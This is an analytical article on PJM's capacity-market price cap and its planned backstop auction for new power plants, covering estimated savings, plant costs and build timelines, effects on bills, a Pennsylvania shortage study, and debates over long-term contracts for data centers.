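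The cap also fell relative to building costs. In 2025, FERC defended the $325 cap partly because it was 52% above the $214 that PJM estimated a new plant would need from the capacity market. By 2026 that estimate had risen to $289, so the cap was only 12% above it.

### How much the cap saves

PJM bought 138,318 accredited MW in July 2026. Its officials said the price without the collar would have been $554.72 across most of the region and as high as $776.69 around Chicago (New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*). Using the lower figure for the whole region gives:

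138,318 MW × ($554.72 − $325) × 365 days = about $11.6 billion

A household that uses 3 kW at the peak would save about $20 a month if its supplier passed on the full price. Each 1,000 MW bought at the higher Chicago price would add $81 million to the total.

Owners might have offered more capacity without the cap, but the price would have stayed at its maximum unless they offered about 5,300 MW more, so the $554.72 figure is fairly reliable for this auction. The $11.6 billion still overstates what customers saved because some suppliers have their own plants or private contracts, as the American Public Power Association notes.

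The Pennsylvania Governor's Office credits the cap with saving $8.3 billion in its first auction and $9.9 billion in its second. The first figure looks much too high. PA Environment Daily reports that the first auction would have cleared at about $389 without the cap, a saving of about $2.9 billion. A saving of $8.3 billion would have required the price to reach the old maximum of about $500. Replacing $8.3 billion with $2.9 billion brings the two-auction total to $12.8 billion, close to the market monitor's $13.1 billion.

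The December auction would have to save more than $15 billion for the extension to reach Pennsylvania's upper estimate of $27 billion in savings.

Data centers benefit from the cap too. One that needs 282 accredited MW would save about $23.6 million a year. That is more than the $17.2 million it would owe for the full 6,831 MW backstop purchase if distributors charged only new data centers. The cap also gives it less reason to cut its power use at the peak, because each megawatt it avoids saves it less money.

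### Whether a higher price would have brought more supply

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026) told FERC that paying existing plants $550 would give them a windfall, because turbine shortages and connection delays kept new plants from responding in time. It noted that PJM's consultant had expected the market to reach that maximum only 4% of the time, not for several years in a row. At that price, the owner of PJM's reference turbine would earn a return on equity of about 30%.

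Opponents answered that investors look at prices over many years. East Kentucky Power Cooperative calculated that owners had received only 38% of what a new plant would have needed over eight auctions. If PJM caps prices in good years, owners may never make up for the bad ones. The lower limit helps a little, but $175 is well below the $289 estimate.

Sales of new capacity have fallen since the first capped auction, according to Power Magazine:

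| Delivery year | New plants and expansions sold |
|---|---|
| 2026/2027 | 2,669 MW |
| 2027/2028 | 774 MW |
| 2028/2029 | 525 MW |

This is weak evidence that the cap discourages building. The cap was almost the same in all three auctions, so it cannot by itself explain the decline. The 2,669 MW was the first increase in four auctions, and PJM (2025) attributed it to the $269.92 price in the auction before the collar began. Owners may have made the quickest expansions first, leaving fewer for later auctions. There was also no uncapped auction in the same years for comparison.

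The earlier price increase probably helped keep some old plants open. Between the July 2024 and July 2025 auctions, owners withdrew plans to retire 17 units totaling about 1,100 MW. But those decisions followed a price below the current cap, so they do not show that owners need $555 to keep plants running.

Unsold offers give a better idea of how much supply the cap kept out. Owners offered 139,595 MW in July 2026, 1,277 MW more than PJM bought, according to NRG's *PJM BRA Results* (2026). Some of the excess probably went unsold for reasons other than the cap, as in the previous auction, when only about 810 MW of the unsold offers were above the cap.

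If PJM could have bought all 1,277 MW at $554.72, the shortfall would have been about a fifth smaller, but the total bill would have risen by $11.9 billion, or about $9 million per extra megawatt for one year. Building a new gas plant at $3,000 per kilowatt costs about $3.8 million per accredited megawatt. On these numbers, PJM was right not to pay every plant more in an auction held less than two years ahead.

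The calculation leaves out plants that developers might start now if they expected high prices in the 2030s. Brattle estimated that a new turbine would need $870 per megawatt-day if its owner could count on that price for only five years. A single auction at $555 would therefore not persuade many developers to build, but repeated price caps could make them less willing to rely on later auctions. In its July auction report, PJM acknowledged that a cap below PJM's usual curve can reduce investment and supply.

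A higher price could also encourage more customers to sell reductions in their demand. About 7.8 GW of these reductions won commitments in the second capped auction, according to a Rosner statement published by FERC. Retail businesses and households supplied only 3.4% of such reductions in PJM's most recent data, which he took as a sign that they face other barriers. Easier sign-up might matter more to them than the difference between $325 and $555.

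### One cap for the whole region

In the last auction before the collar, the price was $466.35 in the Baltimore area and $444.26 in the Dominion zone, compared with $269.92 in most of the region. In *Yaw Letter PJM Tariff Filing Docket No. ER26-1556-000*, Yaw (2026) complained that a uniform cap hides these differences and makes Pennsylvania pay more while Virginia and Maryland pay less. The Buckeye Institute (2026) and other free-market groups objected that the uniform cap spreads costs across states.

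PJM responded that prices can still differ between areas when they are below the cap, but recently the whole region has been at the cap. The cap did remove local price signals. In PJM's simulation without it, a new plant near Chicago would have earned $222 more per megawatt-day than one elsewhere in the region. But the July cap did not raise Pennsylvania's price, since most of the region would have paid $554.72 without it.

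### Two prices for the same capacity

Suppose an old gas plant and a new one each provide 500 accredited MW, so both help equally in a shortage. At $325 per MW-day, the old plant earns about $59 million a year from capacity. The new one earns about $101 million if it wins a backstop commitment at $555.

The Federal Power Act forbids undue discrimination, so PJM needs a good reason for the difference. America's Power, a trade group for coal-fired electricity, argued in 2025 that the collar alone discriminated against existing coal and gas plants. It compared the cap with the cost of special contracts that keep plants open for reliability, and found that none of the plants in its sample could cover their costs at $325, while more than half could at $500. FERC rejected the comparison because those contracts cover a plant's full costs, while other plants also earn money from selling energy.

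That ruling does not settle the two-price question, because under the collar old and new plants receive the same price in the regular auction. FERC dealt with the backstop separately and left its payment rules mostly unchanged.

There are good reasons to pay new plants more. Their owners still have to pay for construction, and they face penalties if they open late. They must also return the difference when the regular price rises above their offer. Paying existing plants $555 as well would mostly reward investments their owners have already made.

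The argument is weaker for an old plant that is about to close. Its owner might need $400 to keep it open, but PJM cannot pay that much in the regular auction and does not let delayed closures into the backstop. PJM could then pay $555 for a new plant to replace it. For 500 MW, that would cost about $28 million a year more than keeping the old plant, without adding to the region's total capacity. PJM can sign a special contract to keep a plant open when its closure would threaten the local grid, but not every plant that would be cheaper to keep than to replace meets that condition.

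The gap may not last long, because the collar ends with the 2029/2030 delivery year, while backstop commitments run until 2043. If the regular price rose to $555 in 2031, existing plants would earn that much too. But PJM has already extended the collar once, and an owner deciding whether to repair an old plant cannot count on the higher price.

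## Whether the auction would bring new plants and lower bills

Supporters of the backstop auction promise new power plants and lower bills. A 15-year commitment makes a plant cheaper to finance, but the developer still needs a turbine, a grid connection and permits. Customers will save money only if the new plants lower the regular capacity price enough to cover the plants' cost.

### What new plants cost

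Gas plants have become much more expensive to build within a few years. *The Risk of Overreaction to Grid Reliability Concerns in Pennsylvania* (O'Leary, 2026) compares two of them. The Guernsey Power Station in Ohio opened in 2023 and cost $1.7 billion, or $907 per kilowatt. The East Riverside Energy Center, a 3,750 MW plant announced this autumn for Fayette County, Pennsylvania, would cost $13 billion, or $3,467 per kilowatt.

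The White House's $15 billion would have built about 16,500 MW at Guernsey's cost per megawatt, but it would build only about 4,300 MW at East Riverside's. If those 4,300 MW received the same 79% credit as PJM's reference turbine, they would count as 3,400 accredited MW, half of the shortfall in the July auction.

The money would support more plants if it covered only part of each one's cost. *PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026), by the power-market modeling firm Aurora Energy Research, assumes construction costs of $2,300 per kilowatt. At that cost, $15 billion would support 6.5 GW if buyers paid for everything a plant produced. Under PJM's design, buyers would pay only for capacity and the owner would cover the rest from energy sales, so the same money would support 10.6 GW. At East Riverside's cost, the 10.6 GW would fall to about 5.8 GW.

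A developer's offer therefore depends heavily on what the plant can earn from energy. Aurora Energy Research's *The Road to Reliability* (2026) estimates the lowest offers that would cover costs for plants opening in Ohio in 2030. The first four rows are present values per kilowatt of rated output:

| | Combined-cycle gas plant | Simple gas turbine | Four-hour battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime cost | $2,423 | $1,841 | $1,077 |
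| Energy earnings during the commitment | $878 | $111 | $362 |
| Earnings after it ends | $275 | $139 | $70 |
| Left for capacity payments to cover | $1,270 | $1,591 | $645 |
| Lowest offer per MW-day | About $500 | $619 | About $500 |

A combined-cycle plant uses its exhaust heat to generate more power, so it burns less fuel per megawatt-hour and earns more from selling energy than a simple turbine. The battery has the least cost left to recover, partly because of a federal tax credit. But it gets credit for a much smaller share of its rated output, so its offer per accredited megawatt is about the same as the combined-cycle plant's.

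The costs of combined-cycle plants and batteries are below PJM's $555 average limit, but a simple turbine could win only alongside cheaper plants. The margin is smaller than it looks, because Aurora states these costs in 2025 dollars and expects many developers to ask for more than the minimum. A combined-cycle plant as expensive as East Riverside would need more than $900 per megawatt-day by the same calculation.

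The 15-year commitment already lowers these offers. Aurora Energy Research assumes that investors would accept an 8% return after inflation on the guaranteed payments, compared with 11% without them. The lower return reduces the combined-cycle plant's lowest offer from about $600 per MW-day to about $500. On 6,831 MW, a $100 reduction is worth $249 million a year.

### Which plants could open in time

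PJM plans to announce the winners on May 10, 2027, and the winning plants must be running by June 1, 2032. *Emergency Energy Auction to Prevent Data Center-driven Rate Increases*, from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, estimates that a combined-cycle plant takes about 50 months to build. A developer who started work the day after the results would finish in July 2031, a month too late for the delivery year that begins that June. The plant would so get the shortest commitment, 11 years, and would rank behind everything that opened sooner.

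Even that schedule depends on having a turbine. PJM says large turbines take three to four years to arrive, but Aurora Energy Research cites reports of five to seven years. If the longer estimate is right, a turbine ordered in May 2027 would arrive between 2032 and 2034, and only developers who had already reserved one could meet the deadline.

Synapse Energy Economics' *Using Advanced Energy Technologies to Support Resource Adequacy in PJM* concludes that storage, solar and wind could open sooner than new gas plants. Synapse wrote it for Advanced Energy United, whose members sell these technologies, but the long wait for gas turbines, which batteries don't need, also supports this conclusion. Upgrades to existing gas and nuclear plants can be quick too, since they need no new site.

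Grid connections are harder to predict. The median connection cost for solar projects in one of PJM's recent study groups was about $320 per kilowatt, four times the earlier level, and the cost for gas plants rose sixfold. Two gas plants proposed by the developer CPV show how widely the estimates vary:

| Plant | Size | Connection cost per kilowatt | Total | Added to its offer per MW-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
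| CPV Shay | 2,100 MW | $86 | $181 million | About $34 |
| CPV Oregon | 1,475 MW | $878 | $1.3 billion | About $345 |

The last column uses Aurora's method for combined-cycle plants. CPV withdrew the Oregon plant after seeing the estimate. A backstop bidder whose project PJM has not yet studied runs the same risk.

The Oregon plant belonged to a program that PJM ran in 2025 to fast-track "shovel-ready" projects. According to Aurora Energy Research, PJM selected only about 4,000 accredited MW due to open before 2029. By February 2026, developers had withdrawn 2,500 accredited MW from the program as a whole. The program's record is probably the best guide to what the auction can deliver in its first years, and it suggests PJM would struggle to find 6,831 MW of early plants at any price.

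A long commitment also does little to help developers secure permits and gas supply. Guaranteed income can help a developer pay for a pipeline contract, but the developer still needs the county to approve the plant. PJM's screening turns away developers who have not made enough progress on these problems, so the winners will tend to be projects that have already overcome the hardest obstacles.

### Whether developers would build them anyway

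A developer with a turbine, a site and a builder might build a plant even without the auction. PJM does not ask bidders to show that they need the commitment, and they would have a strong incentive to claim that they do.

PJM's record suggests that many projects need more than a signed connection agreement to get built. PJM has processed 103 GW of projects with such agreements since 2020, but Aurora Energy Research notes that the four regular auctions through 2027/2028 brought in an average of less than 2 GW of new accredited capacity each. Some of the unbuilt projects lacked financing, which the planned auction can help with, but others lacked permits or equipment.

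Plants bought through the auction can also displace plants that other developers would have built. In February, Aurora Energy Research modeled a backstop purchase of about 6 GW of combined-cycle plants opening between 2032 and 2034. In the model, the region had only about 3 GW more capacity by 2035 than it would have had without the auction, because the new plants lowered the regular capacity price and other developers dropped solar and gas projects in response. The effect should be smaller while the region is badly short of capacity, since the regular price then stays at its maximum and other developers lose little.

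Developers may also delay bidding. PJM's rules already give them a reason to skip the December auction so that they can bid in the March backstop auction, and those who expect another backstop auction later have the same reason to skip March. PJM says it will hold only one. Investors could reasonably doubt that, because Aurora Energy Research says the region needs about 30 GW of new capacity by 2031/2032 under PJM's January forecast.

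### What happened in earlier programs

Other grid operators have tried or considered similar guarantees. New England's operator gave new plants a seven-year fixed capacity price until FERC ordered it to stop in 2020, citing "price suppressive effects". In 2025, New York's operator studied separate payments for new and existing plants and decided against them because of risks to reliability. Aurora Energy Research uses both cases as warnings, but the warnings apply mainly to a permanent system, and FERC made the New England decision before data centers had used up PJM's spare capacity.

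Maryland offers more direct evidence on whether auction winners need long-term contracts. The gas plant at the center of *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* opened in 2017, even though the courts had struck down its state-backed 20-year contract. Gas plants cost far less then, so a developer today might not be able to build one without such a contract.

Britain began offering 15-year capacity agreements to new plants in 2014. A large gas plant planned at Trafford, near Manchester, won one in the first auction, but its developer could not raise the money and the plant was never built. PJM's demand for term sheets or commitment letters from lenders should screen out some projects like Trafford, but lenders can still withdraw if costs rise.

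### What the new plants would do to bills

Backstop winners must offer their capacity at $0 in the regular auctions. The extra supply moves PJM along its demand curve, and any drop in price applies to all the capacity customers buy.

The July 2026 results give a rough idea of the possible saving. The table assumes the same existing supply, no price cap, and new plants that cost the full $555. In the second row, lower demand forecasts have already cut the shortfall to 630 MW.

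| Capacity bought | Regular price without it | Regular price with it | Saved on existing supply | Paid to new plants | Net saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,831 MW | $555 | $444 | $5.6 billion | $1.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 630 MW | $490 | $444 | $2.4 billion | $0.1 billion | $2.2 billion |

A household that uses 3 kW at the peak would save about $114 a year in the first case and $48 in the second, before paying any share of the new plants' cost.

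The small purchase saves more per megawatt because the demand curve keeps the price at its maximum until PJM has 99% of the capacity it needs. In the first row, the first 5,300 MW of new plants would make the grid more reliable without lowering the price.

For the same reason, the larger saving could easily disappear. If half of the 6,831 MW replaced plants that developers would have built anyway, the remaining 3,400 MW would leave the price at $555. Demand growth could also erase the saving. The full purchase would fill less than a quarter of the 30 GW gap that Aurora calculated from PJM's forecast, so the price would probably stay at its maximum.

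While the price cap lasts, it also removes the saving. The $325 cap is below every price in the table, so customers would pay the same regular price with or without the new plants.

Customers could not save much before June 2030, because the first main auction that the new plants could affect is for 2030/2031, just after the cap is due to expire. Backstop charges could begin in June 2028 if any winning plants are running by then, so some customers may pay these charges for two years before the new plants affect the regular price.

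In the longer term, the auction could raise prices. In the February model, Aurora Energy Research found that the backstop plants lowered the regular price by as much as $52 per megawatt-day in the mid-2030s. It then assumed that repeated government intervention would make investors demand a return two percentage points higher on all other new plants. By the end of the decade, the price was as much as $32 higher than it would have been without the auction. For the 3 kW household, that means saving about $54 a year and later paying about $33 a year extra. The later increase depends on Aurora's two-point assumption, and nobody knows how investors will actually react.

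### Pennsylvania's study of shortages

On September 14, the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission released a study of how often PJM could run short of power. The consulting firm Synapse led the work. Its team first modeled which plants owners would build and close through 2040, then estimated how often supply would fall short each year through 2030.

| Scenario | Main assumption | Expected days with a shortage in 2030 |
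|---|---|---|
| No new data centers | None open after 2026 | Less than 0.1 |
| Reference | PJM's 2026 demand forecast and no new policies | 0.59 |
| High load and low supply | More data centers and little new construction | 13.20 |

PJM's standard is at most 0.1 days a year on which some customers lose power. The study found that the region would exceed that limit every year from 2027 through 2030 in both scenarios with data center growth. This measure does not count how many customers would lose power or for how long.

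The worst case, which made the headlines, is reasonable as a stress test but not as a forecast, because it assumes data centers would use over 200 million more megawatt-hours in 2030 than in 2029. All of Pennsylvania used about 150 million in 2025. The increase is like switching on 23,000 MW of data centers within a year and running them around the clock.

The reference case uses PJM's own forecast and still produces almost six times the accepted risk. "That means we're running the grid at the red line," Abe Silverman of Johns Hopkins University said in The Express' *Study warns of electricity shortages unless supply keeps pace with data center* (2026). Leaders of both parties in Pennsylvania's legislature agreed that the problem was serious but blamed each other for it.

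O'Leary argues that the study relies on an exaggerated forecast from PJM. Enverus, an energy analytics firm, expects PJM's peak demand to grow only half as much by 2046 as PJM does, and the two forecasts differ most over the next five years. If PJM's forecast is too high, customers could spend billions of dollars on plants they don't need, at nearly four times Guernsey's cost per kilowatt. The recent cuts to utilities' forecasts support O'Leary's argument. Data centers did use more power than PJM expected in July 2025, but that comparison covered only six months.

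PJM would need new plants even if demand grew more slowly. If peak demand grew half as much between 2026 and 2031 as PJM forecasts, Aurora's 30 GW gap would shrink to about 13 GW, still nearly twice the shortfall from the July auction. A 630 MW purchase would barely change the risk of shortages in 2030 in either case.

### The argument over long contracts

PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, accepts 15-year contracts but wants data centers to sign them. Under its June proposal, each new data center of 5 MW or more would need a contract with a particular new plant. It could arrange the contract privately or get one through a special auction, in which an algorithm would match buyers with plants. If the data center failed, the plant's owner could seek payment only under that contract, and other customers would owe nothing.

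The monitor's plan would protect households better than PJM's. It would also be slower, because it would exclude upgrades, rebuilt plants and demand reduction, some of the quickest sources of capacity. Each plant would have to be in the same local area as its data center and match the data center's use hour by hour. The monitor says its plan avoids jurisdictional problems by placing the duty on load-serving entities. FERC's October decision on curtailment makes that less certain, since the rule would still determine which retail customers must buy a power plant.

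Consumer advocates in several states support the monitor's approach. Joint Consumer Advocates told PJM in the spring that it was "not rational or fair" to bill a supplier that serves no data centers. In August, advocates from Delaware, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington, D.C., asked FERC to reject PJM's first filing or attach conditions to it (Joint Consumer Advocates, *Protest, Motion to Reject, and Alternative Request for the Imposition of Conditions*). PJM's October amendment meets part of their complaint by tying each zone's share more closely to firm data center growth. But a supplier with no data centers can still get a bill if its zone is growing and the distributor doesn't assign the cost to anyone.

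Environmental groups doubt that longer contracts address the real problem. Sierra Club argues in *Principles to Guide PJM Market Reforms* that contracts cannot substitute for better grid connections and more transmission, and CPV's Oregon plant is a good example of this. But a cheap connection would not persuade a lender to finance a $13 billion plant on one year of capacity income, so PJM probably needs longer contracts as well. A group working with the Natural Resources Defense Council told PJM (2026) that data centers should bring their own capacity or accept power cuts. FERC has since rejected PJM's attempt to require that.

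Data center companies have more influence at PJM than these groups do. On June 30, PJM's members rejected the staff's proposals for managing large loads and backed one from the companies' industry group (Aton, 2026, *PJM divided over data center response ahead of key actions*). The best argument for letting the companies make their own deals is that they can choose a plant that suits them and carry the risk themselves. The blog Electron Economics objects that the richest companies will contract privately and leave "a residual everyone else pays for". But private contracts also reduce the amount PJM has to buy, so the residual should shrink as more companies sign them.

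Owners of existing plants worry about competing with new ones that have guaranteed income. Some may close plants that would have been cheaper to keep, and others may sell elsewhere. Aurora Energy Research cites the Cordova plant in Illinois, which agreed to supply capacity to a utility in the neighboring Midwest market for 2027/2028 after PJM's price collar was announced. That deal is better evidence about the effect of the collar than about the effect of long contracts. The auction's effect on existing plants depends on its size. A purchase of 6,831 MW would equal almost 5% of the region's current capacity, while 630 MW would be less than half a percent, too little to threaten many old plants unless PJM keeps holding backstop auctions.
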